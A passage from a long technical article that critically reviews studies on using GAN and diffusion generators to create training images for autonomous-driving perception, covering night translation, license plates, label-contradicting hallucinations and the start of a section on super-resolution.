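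The result of 44.5 has two weaknesses that the repeated runs do not reveal. First, the GAN still needed real night images. It had already learned from two public driving datasets, and the researchers tuned it on 1,800 unlabeled pairs of day and night images from their own car. The method therefore reduces labeling but still requires driving at night to collect images. Second, the night test images contain only 12 motorbikes, yet motorbikes determine a third of the mAP. Detecting one more motorbike could raise the mAP by roughly 3 points.

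Xu and colleagues also worried that the detector might learn to rely on the GAN's artifacts if every night image came from a GAN and every day image from a camera. They used both generators to convert day images to night and back, then added the resulting GAN day images to the training set. Night mAP rose from 44.5 to 45.0 and day mAP from 64.3 to 65.5. In another trial, they changed the cycle loss so that pixels showing vehicles counted ten times as much as background, and night mAP reached 45.5. Both ideas are sensible, but these differences are smaller than the spread between identical runs in the comparison of 150 images, so neither result is strong evidence of an improvement.

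Their last experiment concerned sharp cut-ins, rare events in which another vehicle abruptly changes lanes in front of the car. The recordings contained only 11, all of which the researchers kept for testing. To make training examples, they simulated a vehicle cutting in, laid its outline over the label maps of real drives, and used pix2pixHD to generate the frames. They trained a video classifier on 97 generated cut-ins, 110 generated clips of normal driving and 94 real clips of normal driving. The classifier was 76% accurate on 22 real clips, half of them cut-ins.

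That is better than guessing, but 22 clips is a very small sample. If the classifier labeled 17 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 90%. The classifier also missed about a third of the cut-ins. When the researchers pasted only the generated vehicle into real frames, accuracy fell to 56%. They suspect the classifier relied on the pasted vehicle's mismatched colors instead of its motion.

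### What happens as real night images are added

Lida Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, repeated the night experiment on a much larger scale, with the public dataset BDD100K. Each of five training sets contained 40,000 real images, with a growing share taken at night. Xu trained a small YOLO detector on each set, once as it was and once with night images from a CycleGAN, and measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on real night images only:

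| Real day images | Real night images | Night mAP without GAN images | Night mAP with GAN images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 | 6.1 |
| 35,000 | 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 | 2.4 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 | 2.1 |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 0.2 |

With no real night images in the detector's training set, using the GAN added 6.1 points. Replacing 5,000 day images with real night images added 10.1 points, so the GAN provided about 60% of the gain from real images. But the GAN was trained on 4,386 real night images, and a company that had those images could label them for the detector instead. Labeling them would take about 150 hours at the two minutes per image estimated earlier for drawing boxes, and would probably improve the detector more than training a GAN on them.

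The two approaches also work together. With 5,000 real night images plus generated ones, the detector scored 44.3, slightly above its 44.1 with 15,000 real night images and no generated ones. Generated images can replace so many real ones here because additional real ones no longer help much either. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 real night images raised the score by only 2.2 points. This may be partly because the detector is small and made only 20 passes through the data.

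The 0.2-point difference in the last row is not a measurable gain, because Lida Xu used a single random seed and the table contains a small reversal of about the same size (45.5, then 45.4). Xu also doesn't give the number of generated images. According to Xu's formula, the enlarged training set contains real and generated night images but no day photographs. Xu reports no daytime scores, so it's unclear how well the resulting detector works by day. Translation doesn't always help on this dataset either. In *Bridging Day and Night* (2026), some methods produced a worse detector than training on day images alone.

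Newer generators show a similar pattern for pedestrians. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) translates day images with a diffusion model whose training penalizes it for distorting or removing pedestrians. The paper evaluates detectors by log-average miss rate, the share of pedestrians a detector misses, averaged over several levels of false alarms, so lower is better.

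| Night training data | Miss rate, Pedestron | Miss rate, YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 19% |
| Generated images | 16% | 18% |
| Generated images and some real ones | 14% | 17% |
| Full set of real images | 14% | 16% |

Generated images alone closed two thirds of the gap to training on the full set of real images for the Pedestron detector, but only one third for YOLO. Results from a single detector are therefore weak evidence about a generator. Pedestron matched its performance with the full real set once the researchers added real night images equal in number to 20% of the generated set.

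Generated images can still improve a detector when a company has plenty of real data. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) presents a diffusion-based video generator from NVIDIA, which made seven versions of each real driving clip with different weather and light. With 2,000 real clips, adding the generated ones raised the average precision of a 3D object detector from 29.9 to 33.7, a gain of 3.8 points. With 20,000 real clips, the gain was still 3.0 points, from 45.9 to 48.9.

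The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on how much real data exists for the scarce condition rather than on the total. Half of the images in Lida Xu's last training set already showed night, so the GAN had no shortage to fill. NVIDIA's larger collection contained ten times as many clips but could still be short of fog, rain or darkness. But more generated video was not always better. In a test with several cameras, average precision rose from 33.3 to 34.5 when each training pass included one generated clip per two real ones, but only to 33.5 at a ratio of one to one.

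### License plates

License plates are well suited to generated data because they follow strict rules and their labels are just strings of characters. In *Advancing Multinational License Plate Recognition Through Synthetic and Real Data Fusion*, Laroca, Estevam and colleagues (2026) made synthetic plates in three ways and measured what each contributes. One method prints random characters on blank plate templates. Another, called permutation, cuts out the characters in a photograph of a plate and rearranges them. The third, pix2pix, draws a plate from a map in which each color stands for a particular character or plate layout.

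This GAN was trained on images made with the permutation method. The researchers rearranged the characters on about 2,000 photographs to produce more than a million plates, and paired each plate with its map. Many of the GAN's own plates had defects, such as a character halfway between 0 and 8. The researchers therefore ran an existing plate reader on millions of them and, for each of six layouts, kept the 50,000 that it read with the highest confidence. This removed most of the defective plates, but also some of the more unusual good ones.

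They trained 16 text-reading models on various combinations and tested them on eight public datasets. A plate counted as correct only if the model read every character correctly. These are averages over all models and datasets, after straightening the plates:

| Training images | Plates read correctly |
|---|---|
| 100,000 template plates, no real ones | 46.5% |
| 15,000 real plates with ordinary augmentation | 88.1% |
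| Real and 300,000 permuted plates | 93.6% |
| Real and 100,000 template plates | 94.7% |
| Real and 300,000 GAN plates | 95.2% |
| Real, template and permuted plates | 95.5% |
| Real, template, permuted and GAN plates | 96.4% |

Adding GAN plates to the real ones raises accuracy by 7.1 points, but adding template plates, which need no neural network, raises it by 6.6. When a training set already contains both of the simpler kinds, the GAN plates add only 0.9 points. That still cuts errors by a fifth, from 4.5% to 3.6% of plates, which matters to a toll operator who reads millions of them. Part of the gain may come from the reader that filtered the GAN plates, because the researchers did not test unfiltered ones.

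Laroca and colleagues also trained models on only 10% of the real training set. Without synthetic plates, the best model, TRBA, read 0.9% of plates correctly. With them, it read 94.5%. This is the most dramatic contrast in the paper, but it doesn't isolate the GAN's effect, because the synthetic plates also include template and permuted ones. The baseline is also suspiciously poor. TRBA trained for 300,000 steps of 128 images regardless of the training set's size, so it saw each of the roughly 1,500 real plates more than 25,000 times. It probably memorized them, and a shorter training run might have done much better.

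The test on Chinese plates is more convincing, because the models had not trained on any images from the test datasets. On one of these datasets, CLPD, synthetic plates raised TRBA's score from 90.1% to 96.2% when the training set contained 506 real Chinese plates. When it contained more than 100,000, the score still rose from 94.5% to 97.3%, halving the errors. Large plate collections tend to contain too many plates from particular regions, and synthetic plates can correct this because their makers choose the characters. But the scores don't cover the Chinese character that begins each plate. The researchers treated all such characters as one class, and their GAN drew a blur in that position.

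Synthetic plates also can't cover layouts that their designers left out. Some of the errors on CLPD were on the green plates of electric vehicles, which have eight characters. The researchers had deliberately made no templates for layouts absent from their real training data, and the GAN could not have generated this one on its own.

### Simpler ways to get the same gain

Few studies of street images include simple alternatives of this kind. An early exception is Roy Chowdhury, Tornberg and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Augmentation with Reinforcement Learning and GANs*, a study of American traffic signs by researchers at Volvo and several universities. They trained a YOLO detector on day images plus various kinds of artificial images and tested it on 1,992 real night images:

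| Added training images | Precision at night | Recall at night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| CycleGAN | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| GAN with a penalty for changing the sign | 76.1% | 67.7% |
| Day images darkened by a formula | 75.6% | 70.8% |
| 3D models of signs in real night photographs | 78.8% | 76.8% |
| Ordinary edits chosen by a search program | 78.6% | 69.2% |
| The same edits and the GAN with the penalty | 83.2% | 70.7% |

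The formula darkens bright pixels more than dark ones, darkens the top half again to imitate a night sky, and then puts the original sign back. It needs no training, yet it did slightly better than either GAN alone if precision and recall count equally. CycleGAN often made the signs too dark to read, so the detector was learning from boxes around black patches. The 3D models gave the best recall, but somebody has to build a model of each sign by hand. GANs have improved since 2019, but a paper that compares its generator only with "no augmentation" doesn't show whether darkening the images would have been enough.

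*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* includes such a comparison for lane detection, between generated video and Albumentations, a free library that imitates rain, fog and darkness by simple changes to the pixels. On a test set from Waymo, the lane detector's F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 42.8 without augmentation, 44.6 with the library and 45.1 with generated video. The library thus achieved more than three quarters of the gain over all conditions. At night, however, the scores were 40.2, 41.2 and 45.5. The generator was therefore worth using mainly for night scenes, which filters imitate poorly.

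*Generation of Synthetic Images for Pedestrian Detection Using a Sequence of GANs* (Seib, Roosen and colleagues, 2024) reports large gains without this kind of control. The researchers chained three GANs. The first draws a label map of a street, the second adds the outline of a pedestrian, and the third, SPADE, turns the map into a photo-like image. Adding 5,000 of these images to 10,500 real ones raised the F-score from 76.9 to 86.1 for people within 10 meters, and from 61.8 to 73.9 for people 10 to 20 meters away. The researchers concede that the generated images are poor in quality and look very similar to one another.

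Seib and colleagues suggest that the GAN images improved detection, despite not being realistic, because the GANs emphasize features that matter to a detector. They also note that their real images show mostly people close to the camera, while the generated ones include many at a distance, which is consistent with the larger gain in detecting distant people. The GANs may also have passed on information from Cityscapes, the dataset they were trained on. The researchers did not test adding Cityscapes photographs directly to their own images, so we can't tell whether the GANs contributed anything beyond those photographs. The improvement also depended on first training the detector on 100,000 synthetic images from an outside supplier. Without that step, adding the GAN images raised precision but lowered recall, so the detector missed more people.

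### Gains that come from longer training

Adding images to a training set often also means training for longer. A detector that hasn't finished learning will improve with more epochs (passes through the training set) even if it gets no new images. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* that the extra training explains most of the benefit reported for earlier generators of driving video. Researchers usually train one detector on generated images and then on real ones, and compare it with a detector trained only on the real ones for half as many epochs in total.

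On nuScenes, a detector trained on 28,130 real samples for the standard number of epochs reached an mAP of 34.5. Detectors that also used generated images from two earlier systems, Panacea and SubjectDrive, reached 37.1 and 38.1. Zeng and colleagues trained on the real samples alone for twice as long and got 38.4, higher than with either generator.

The argument holds up well for these two systems but is weaker for three others in the same comparison. MagicDrive, for example, has a higher mAP than the standard baseline but a much lower overall nuScenes score (39.8 against 46.9), which suggests that its researchers used a different detector or different settings. For such systems, a fair comparison would require retraining the same detector.

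Zeng and colleagues then applied the stricter test to their own method, Dream4Drive. It places a 3D model of an object, such as a bus, at a chosen position in a recorded video, and a diffusion model redraws the scene with suitable shadows and reflections. They added 420 of these images, about 1.5% of the real total. As a further control, they pasted the same 3D models into the video without the diffusion model. At a higher image resolution, the mAP was:

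| Training length | Real images only | With pasted objects | With Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

After standard training, Dream4Drive appears to add 4.6 points, but simple pasting alone adds 4.0. When training runs three times as long, pasting adds nothing and Dream4Drive's advantage shrinks to 1.4 points. That advantage is probably real, because when the researchers repeated the experiment with two other choices of scenes, the scores after triple-length training were 44.3 and 44.5. At the lower resolution of the earlier systems, however, the gain after training twice as long was only 0.3 points, too little to support the researchers' claim that generated data beat real data at equal training length.

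Using 35 edited scenes instead of 7 lowered the mAP after double training to 42.3, practically the same as with real images alone. Zeng and colleagues suspect that too many unusual scenes crowd out the ordinary ones. Adding rain and night versions of the original 420 images raised the score by 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the variety of the generated images seems to matter more than their number.

Longer training may also explain part of the result at Volkswagen. Adding 3,511 generated images doubled the number of images in each of the 200 epochs, so the detector trained for twice as long. But adding just 150 generated images lengthened training by only 4% and still raised night mAP from 20.5 to 34.3, so most of that gain must have come from the content of the images. The further rise to 44.5 could have come from the additional images, the longer training or both, because Xu and colleagues did not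 train a detector on the smaller set for the same number of steps. In the license plate study, 12 of the 16 models trained for a fixed number of steps, so adding synthetic plates did not lengthen their training.

### The comparisons a fair test needs

Suppose a company has many labeled day images and a few thousand unlabeled night images. To find out whether a generator is worth using, it would have to train the same detector on at least four sets:

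1. The day images alone.
2. The day images and copies darkened by a simple formula.
3. The day images and night versions from a generator trained on the unlabeled night images.
4. The day images and the real night images, after someone has labeled them.

Each detector should train several times with different random seeds, each time until its score on separate real images stops rising. The final test should use real images from other drives, with enough objects in every class. Lida Xu's experiment lacks the darkened copies, and the experiment by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues lacks the labeled night images. Such a comparison would also show the cost of each option.

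Until someone runs such a test, the published numbers are only a rough guide. A generator can add 6 to 24 points of night mAP to a detector trained only on daytime images, though the 24-point gain came from a small dataset of highway scenes. When thousands of labeled real night images are available, a gain of 1 to 2 points is more realistic. For tasks that need pixel-perfect labels, which can take hours per image, the time saved may make generated images worthwhile even if the gain is small.

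An increase in mAP can also hide losses in the classes that matter most. After triple training, Dream4Drive raised average precision from 36.7 to 40.8 for buses and from 48.8 to 50.1 for pedestrians, but it fell from 45.4 to 43.9 for bicycles. A company that checked only mAP could release a detector that was worse at finding cyclists without noticing.

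## Why do generated images contradict their labels?

A generated image can contradict its label because an adversarial loss rewards the generator for matching the target images as a collection, not for preserving the content of each scene. If the target images contain more traffic lights or trees than the source images, the generator can lower its loss by adding some. The engineer then copies the labels from the source image, and they no longer match the scene. Researchers call the added content a hallucination.

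### What an adversarial loss rewards

Suppose an engineer trains a day-to-night translator on photographs, and traffic lights appear in 10% of the day photographs but 40% of the night ones, perhaps because the night recordings come from busier streets. As long as the generator changes only the lighting, the best possible discriminator gives a translated image a score of 40/(40 + 10) = 0.8 if it contains a traffic light and 60/(60 + 90) = 0.4 if it doesn't. Adding a traffic light therefore doubles an image's score.

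The pressure disappears only when 400 of the 1,000 translated images contain a traffic light. Only 100 of the day photographs had one, so the generator has to add a light to at least 300 of the other 900, and to more if it erases the lights from any of the original 100. The copied labels contain boxes only for the original lights, so at least three quarters of the translated images that show a traffic light have no box for it. The night-to-day generator is under the opposite pressure and has to erase the lights from at least three quarters of the images that contain them.

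Real training doesn't reach a perfect match, so the actual share of wrong images is probably lower. But hallucinations can also occur when the shares are equal. *Bridging Day and Night* argues that discriminators tend to rely on superficial signs of night, such as a red or green glow against a dark background. A generator can therefore make almost any image look more like night by adding a taillight or a traffic signal. Zhu and colleagues saw a harmless version of this when they used CycleGAN to translate Monet's paintings into photographs. Daytime scenes often came out as sunsets, which satisfied both the adversarial loss and the cycle loss.

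### Why translating back does not prevent it

Balancing the two collections removes one cause of hallucination but not the underlying ambiguity. Suppose the day and night collections each have 1,000 images, 400 of which contain a traffic light. The generator could erase the lights from 100 images and add lights to 100 others. The totals would still match, but 200 images would have wrong labels.

*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in general terms. Let $m$ be a reshuffling that turns day images into other day images without changing how often each kind of image occurs. If $G$ is the correct translator, then $G(m(x))$ produces the same collection of night images as $G(x)$, so a loss that compares collections has the same value for both. Such reshufflings exist for all continuous distributions under mild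 conditions. The argument applies to both GANs and newer methods such as flow matching, because they all match distributions.

The cycle loss ought to catch these errors, but it can't if the second generator undoes the reshuffling. Let $F$ be the correct translator from night to day, and replace the correct pair with $G'(x) = G(m(x))$ and $F'(y) = m^{-1}(F(y))$. The round trip then gives

$$F'(G'(x)) = m^{-1}\big(F(G(m(x)))\big) = m^{-1}(m(x)) = x$$

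A pair of generators can mislabel photographs and still have zero cycle loss, as long as it returns every photograph to its original state. Zhu and colleagues report that CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings when it turned Cityscapes photographs into label maps. The other generator can swap them back, so the cycle loss doesn't penalize the error. *AlignFlow* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for translators that are exactly invertible by design.

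These proofs show that wrong solutions exist, but they don't show that training will find them. CycleGAN handles changes of color and texture well but hardly alters shapes. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, CycleGAN made minimal changes. This tendency probably explains why most cars and buildings stay in place when CycleGAN turns day into night. But it does little to prevent false traffic lights and taillights, which need only a few bright pixels.

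Additional information can remove the ambiguity. One approach is to match several pairs of smaller collections instead of one large pair. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) develops this approach further. In the example, the engineer would match day images that contain traffic lights with night images that contain them, and do the same for images without lights. Someone would have to record whether each image contains a light, but that is much quicker than drawing boxes.

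Shrestha and colleagues prove that even one correct pair of images can be enough if each part of the input affects only a limited part of the output. In practice, they find that up to ten pairs are usually enough for images of 128 by 128 pixels. A fixed traffic camera could supply such pairs if its view contained no moving vehicles. But the proof assumes that each day image has exactly one correct night version, which isn't true of a real street.

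### Information hidden in faint patterns

If the generator has added traffic lights to some images, it is harder for $F$ to reconstruct the original day photographs. When a night image contains a traffic light, $F$ has to remove it only if the original photograph didn't have one, and nothing visible in the night image shows whether it did.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) showed how CycleGAN solves problems of this sort in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. A map contains far less detail than a photograph, yet photographs converted to maps and back were nearly unchanged. In one of them, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the intermediate map showed the roof as solid gray. When the researchers increased the contrast of the generated maps, fine patterns became visible in areas that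 had looked empty.

They then added random noise to the maps before translating them back. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too weak for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as far stronger noise did. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which varies slowly across the image, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint, fine-grained patterns rather than in the map's visible content.

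The cycle loss can be low even when a label is wrong, because a faint pattern is enough for $F$ to redraw an erased pedestrian. $G$ can mark an added traffic light in the same way, so that $F$ removes it. Chu and colleagues attribute these patterns to the difference in detail between their two domains, and night photographs also show less detail than day photographs. Xu and colleagues at Volkswagen gave vehicle pixels more weight in the cycle loss. This increases the penalty when $F$ fails to redraw a vehicle, but the vehicle still doesn't have to be visible in the night image.

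One remedy is to filter out the faint patterns, so that only visible content can carry the information. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) did this for microscope images of cell nuclei, and segmentation networks trained on the generated images improved. Such a filter is riskier for road scenes because distant pedestrians and traffic lights are also fine detail, and it could remove them too.

### A controlled test with brain scans

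The clearest demonstration that target images cause hallucinations comes from medicine. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) translated brain scans from one type of MRI to another. They started with 1,700 slices, half of which showed a tumor, and kept 300 for testing. They trained a CycleGAN on each of eleven mixtures of images. The source images were always half healthy and half tumor slices, while the share of tumor slices among the target images rose from 0% to 100% across the mixtures. A faithful translation would have kept every tumor and added none, whatever the share in the target images.

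The more tumors the target images contained, the more often a separate classifier found a tumor in the translated test images. CycleGAN removed tumors when all the target images were healthy and added them to healthy brains when all the target images showed tumors. The classifier was about 80% accurate, so the exact rates are uncertain, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain the trend. The changes are also visible in the published scans.

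Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment with two methods that train on matching pairs of scans. A conditional GAN gave more stable diagnoses than CycleGAN, but the tumors in its images still tended to grow as the share of tumors in the training data rose. A network with no discriminator, trained only to minimize pixel differences, was the most consistent and failed mainly when its training data contained no tumors. Paired data reduces the problem, but a generator can still distort things that are too rare or too common in its training set.

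The researchers warn doctors against interpreting such scans, but they don't want to discourage using translated images for data augmentation. The experiment still matters for augmentation, because removing a tumor makes the image's "tumor" label false. Road datasets will rarely differ as much as 0% and 100%, so the effect on them should usually be smaller.

### Objects in the wrong part of the picture

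Two image collections can contain similar amounts of each kind of object and still cause hallucinations if the objects appear in different places. Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021) studied translations from the game Grand Theft Auto V to the style of Cityscapes in *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement*. The top of a game image usually shows sky, but the top of a Cityscapes image is more likely to show trees. The bottom of a Cityscapes image often shows the hood of the recording car with its star-shaped logo. A discriminator can therefore recognize many real photographs from trees at the top or the logo at the bottom, so the generator learns to add trees to the sky and star-shaped logos to the road.

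The researchers found these errors in the output of several earlier methods. MUNIT added trees, and CyCADA added star logos despite a loss that penalizes changes of class. The researchers suspect that this loss failed because the network that checks the classes was trained only on unmodified game images.

Their remedy is to show the discriminator patches that cover about 7% of the image, where earlier methods used 30 to 50%, and to pair each game patch with a real patch of similar content. The discriminator then compares sky with sky, so it can't use the presence of trees to tell game images from real ones. To test this, they measured how far patches of the translated images differed from real patches containing the same classes, at several levels of detail. At the second-coarsest level, the distance was 9.50 with patches 400 pixels wide and 4.30 with patches 196 pixels wide. Matching the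 patches by content lowered it to 3.61, although the score for the finest textures got worse.

Richter and colleagues did not train a detector on their images, so the effect on perception is unknown. Small patches alone wouldn't stop a generator from adding traffic lights, because a distant light fits in a small patch, so matching patches by content matters more for preventing that error.

The amounts can differ as well. Savkin (2023), in *Synthetic Data for Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis written at BMW and the Technical University of Munich, counted pixels in a public dataset from a video game. It had almost three times as much sky as Cityscapes and about half as much vegetation. Savkin selected game images so that the class shares came closer to those of Cityscapes, trained CycleGAN on this selection, and used the translated images to train a segmentation network.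 On real Cityscapes images, its overlap scores (IoU, in percent) were:

| Training images | Mean of 19 classes | Sky | Vegetation | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game images, not translated | 21.7 | 36.8 | 75.5 | 23.6 |
| Translated by CycleGAN | 32.4 | 41.7 | 71.5 | 21.1 |
| Translated by CycleGAN after rebalancing | 39.7 | 74.5 | 79.3 | 32.5 |

Ordinary CycleGAN raised the mean score by 10.7 points but made the network worse at recognizing vegetation and traffic lights. Rebalancing reversed both losses and improved sky most, as expected if the generator had been painting trees over the sky. But rebalancing requires labels for the real images and doesn't help every class. When Savkin used another real dataset, KITTI, as the target, rebalancing raised the mean from 19.6 to 21.8 but lowered the score for road from 68.0 to 39.7.

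Rebalancing also discards training data. In the traffic light example, raising the share of day images with a light from 10% to 40% would mean keeping all 100 images with a light and only 150 of the 900 without. The engineer could still translate all 1,000 photographs after training.

Generators can also erase objects that look unlike anything in the target images. Savkin inserted computer models of pedestrians into real Cityscapes photographs and used a GAN to make them look more natural. The discriminator quickly learned to recognize the artificial figures, and the easiest way for the generator to remove that clue was to remove the pedestrians. Savkin's solution gives one discriminator only the pedestrian pixels and another only the rest. An image region without a person no longer passes as real to the pedestrian discriminator, and the figures stayed in the translated images.

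### What each error teaches a detector

An object added by the generator has no label, so the detector learns to ignore real objects of that kind. If the detector draws a box around a hallucinated traffic light, the loss function treats the box as a false alarm, and training lowers the detector's confidence in similar boxes. When the training set also contains the original day photographs, where traffic lights are labeled, the detector may learn to report lights by day and ignore them at night.

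When translation erases an object, its label remains as a box around empty background. If the object was a pedestrian, training penalizes the detector for not finding one on bare road. The detector can reduce the penalty by reporting pedestrians in dark patches, which causes false alarms, or by relying on the surroundings, such as a nearby crosswalk. It can be hard to tell whether translation has erased an object or only darkened it, since real night photographs also contain barely visible people.

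Training on displaced objects makes the detector draw boxes in slightly wrong positions. This matters most for small objects. If a pedestrian in a box of 20 by 50 pixels moves sideways by 5 pixels, the overlap with the old box is 15 × 50 = 750 pixels and the combined area is 1,250, for an IoU of 0.60. After a shift of 10 pixels the IoU is only 0.33, and the label is in effect an empty box next to an unlabeled pedestrian. A car of 200 by 150 pixels still has an IoU of 0.90 after a 10-pixel shift. Displacement is probably less common than the other two errors in day-to-night translation, because CycleGAN changes shapes very little.

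Some errors don't affect bounding boxes. If translation turns a green light red, the label "traffic light" remains correct, and the change wouldn't affect mAP unless each color had its own class. A system trained on such images to read the signal's color would learn to misread it.

### Hallucinated traffic lights at night

*Bridging Day and Night* measured the effect of these errors on BDD100K. The researchers trained a detector on 36,728 real day images together with night versions from one of eleven translation methods, including their own. They tested it on 3,929 real night images with nine classes of object. For comparison, they trained one detector on the day images alone and another on 27,971 real night images. All scores are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

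| Training images | Type of translation | mAP | Car | Person | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day images alone | | 13.75 | 25.21 | 12.99 | 8.28 |
| Day and DDIB | Diffusion | 10.67 | 20.40 | 10.75 | 3.80 |
| Day and InstructPix2Pix | Diffusion | 10.84 | 21.76 | 11.89 | 3.45 |
| Day and DRIT | GAN | 12.68 | 25.16 | 11.84 | 6.49 |
| Day and CycleGAN | GAN | 13.16 | 26.08 | 12.52 | 4.60 |
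| Day and Cycle-Diffusion | Diffusion | 13.62 | 26.49 | 13.54 | 4.91 |
| Day and CUT | GAN | 14.10 | 28.31 | 14.13 | 5.36 |
| Day and UNSB | Schrödinger bridge | 14.27 | 28.35 | 14.65 | 5.93 |
| Day and DUNIT | Uses object boxes | 14.87 | 28.03 | 14.49 | 4.43 |
| Day and InstaFormer | Uses object boxes | 14.93 | 27.25 | 14.04 | 6.33 |
| Day and MGUIT | Uses object boxes | 15.08 | 27.48 | 14.52 | 6.18 |
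| Day and the new method | Suppresses hallucinations | 17.40 | 30.01 | 15.35 | 8.55 |
| Real night images alone | | 17.86 | 32.59 | 14.43 | 11.93 |

Five of the ten earlier methods produced a worse detector than no translation, and all ten made the detector worse at finding traffic lights. With CycleGAN, average precision for traffic lights fell from 8.28 to 4.60, which accounts for about 70% of its net loss in mAP. DUNIT, InstaFormer and MGUIT use the boxes during training to translate labeled objects more carefully, which raised their mAP. But they don't control what happens outside the boxes, where false lights appear.

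The new method adds two safeguards to UNSB, which produces the night image in several steps. At each step, the generator predicts the finished night image, and the program mixes this prediction with the current image and a little noise.

One is a discriminator with two outputs. The first is the usual score for how much the image resembles a night photograph. The second assigns every pixel to an object class or to the background. To train this part, the researchers used real night images with labeled boxes and had SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, find the exact outline of the object in each box. When the discriminator processes a translated image, a loss penalizes any sign of an object outside the labeled areas:

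$$L_{\text{hl}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_{i1}^2 + p_{i2}^2 + \dots + p_{iC}^2\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels labeled as background, $C$ is the number of object classes, and $p_{ic}$ is the estimated probability that background pixel $i$ belongs to class $c$. A background pixel with an estimated probability of 0.8 of being a traffic light adds 0.64 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.01. The generator can lower this loss by removing the false traffic light.

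The other safeguard uses class prototypes. A prototype is the average of the generator's internal features for all labeled night objects of one class, such as traffic lights or cars. The program updates the prototypes throughout training. Wherever a background pixel looks more like an object than like background, a second loss pushes its features away from the prototypes and toward the features of the same pixel in the day photograph, so that a wall by day still resembles a wall at night.

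The researchers removed each loss in turn to see how much it contributed:

| Losses in use | mAP | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.11 | 5.48 |
| Hallucination loss only | 15.55 | 7.01 |
| Prototype loss only | 16.43 | 7.45 |
| Both | 17.40 | 8.55 |

This is good evidence that hallucinations cause much of the damage, because the basic translation method, the day images and the detector stay the same. Longer training can't explain the gain, since every detector trained for 40,000 steps. But the researchers did not count hallucinated objects, and the two losses also improve classes that seem less prone to hallucination, such as buses, whose score rose from 19.66 to 26.02. Some of the gain may therefore come from better images in general.

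For traffic lights, the full method scores 8.55, barely above the 8.28 from day images alone and far below the 11.93 from real night images. It prevents most of the harm to this class but adds little benefit. Both safeguards also cover only objects outside the labeled areas. They don't check whether a labeled pedestrian is still visible. A more general loss, which compares features before and after translation, has to do that.

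The practical benefit is less clear than it appears from the scores, because the method needs boxes on real night images to train the discriminator and compute the prototypes. A company that has 27,971 labeled night images can train a detector on them directly and get 17.86. Adding the day images might raise that further, but the researchers did not test this. The method would be more useful if it worked with a few hundred labeled night images, which is also untested.

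### Why other studies found gains from CycleGAN

CycleGAN lowered mAP slightly here, but raised it by 24 points at Volkswagen and by about 6 points in Lida Xu's experiment, which also used BDD100K. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

Volkswagen's detector detected only cars, motorbikes and big vehicles, so hallucinated traffic lights could not lower its score. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average for cars, buses, trucks and motorbikes in *Bridging Day and Night* also fell slightly with CycleGAN, from 16.7 to 16.3. Volkswagen's detector was also trained on just 3,511 day images, all from highways, so it could improve far more with any additional variety than one trained on 36,728.

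The choice of score also affects the result. Lida Xu counted a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5, while the average over thresholds up to 0.95 also requires precise edges. If translation blurs or shifts a car's outline, a detector trained on the translated images may find more cars at night but draw its boxes less accurately, which would raise its score at 0.5 but could lower the average.

Image size affects small objects most. *Bridging Day and Night* shrank all images to 512 by 512 pixels. BDD100K frames are 1,280 pixels wide, so a traffic light 15 pixels wide shrinks to 6. At that size, it's hard to distinguish a real light from a hallucinated one, and false examples may do more damage. The detectors also differed. Lida Xu used a small YOLO model, while *Bridging Day and Night* used the larger Faster R-CNN.

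No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. The results may still be compatible with each other. In Savkin's experiment, one set of CycleGAN images raised the average score over all classes by half but lowered the score for traffic lights.

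## Does super-resolution help to read distant vehicles and license plates?

Super-resolution, which produces a larger, sharper image from a low-resolution one, makes distant license plates much easier for an ordinary plate reader to read. But readers trained on the blurred frames do almost as well without it. There is less evidence on whether it helps to spot distant objects from a moving car, and the results are mixed. Unlike generated training data, super-resolution runs while the system is in use, so it adds delay, and a mistake affects a decision about a real vehicle.

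### How a GAN sharpens an image

A small image doesn't determine its larger version. When an image shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, one pixel replaces 16, and many different sets of 16 pixels have the same average. The generator has to pick one of them, based on what it learned in training. SRGAN, which Ledig and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains it as follows:

1. Shrink a sharp photograph $y$ to a quarter of its width and height, which gives a small image $x$.
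2. Let the generator enlarge $x$ to an image $G(x)$ of the original size.
3. Compare $G(x)$ with $y$, and let a discriminator estimate whether $G(x)$ is a real photograph.
4. Adjust the generator to lower its loss, and adjust the discriminator to tell the two kinds of image apart.

Loss functions of this type have up to three terms, with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\|G(x) - y\|^2 + b\,\|\phi(G(x)) - \phi(y)\|^2 - c\,\log D(G(x))$$

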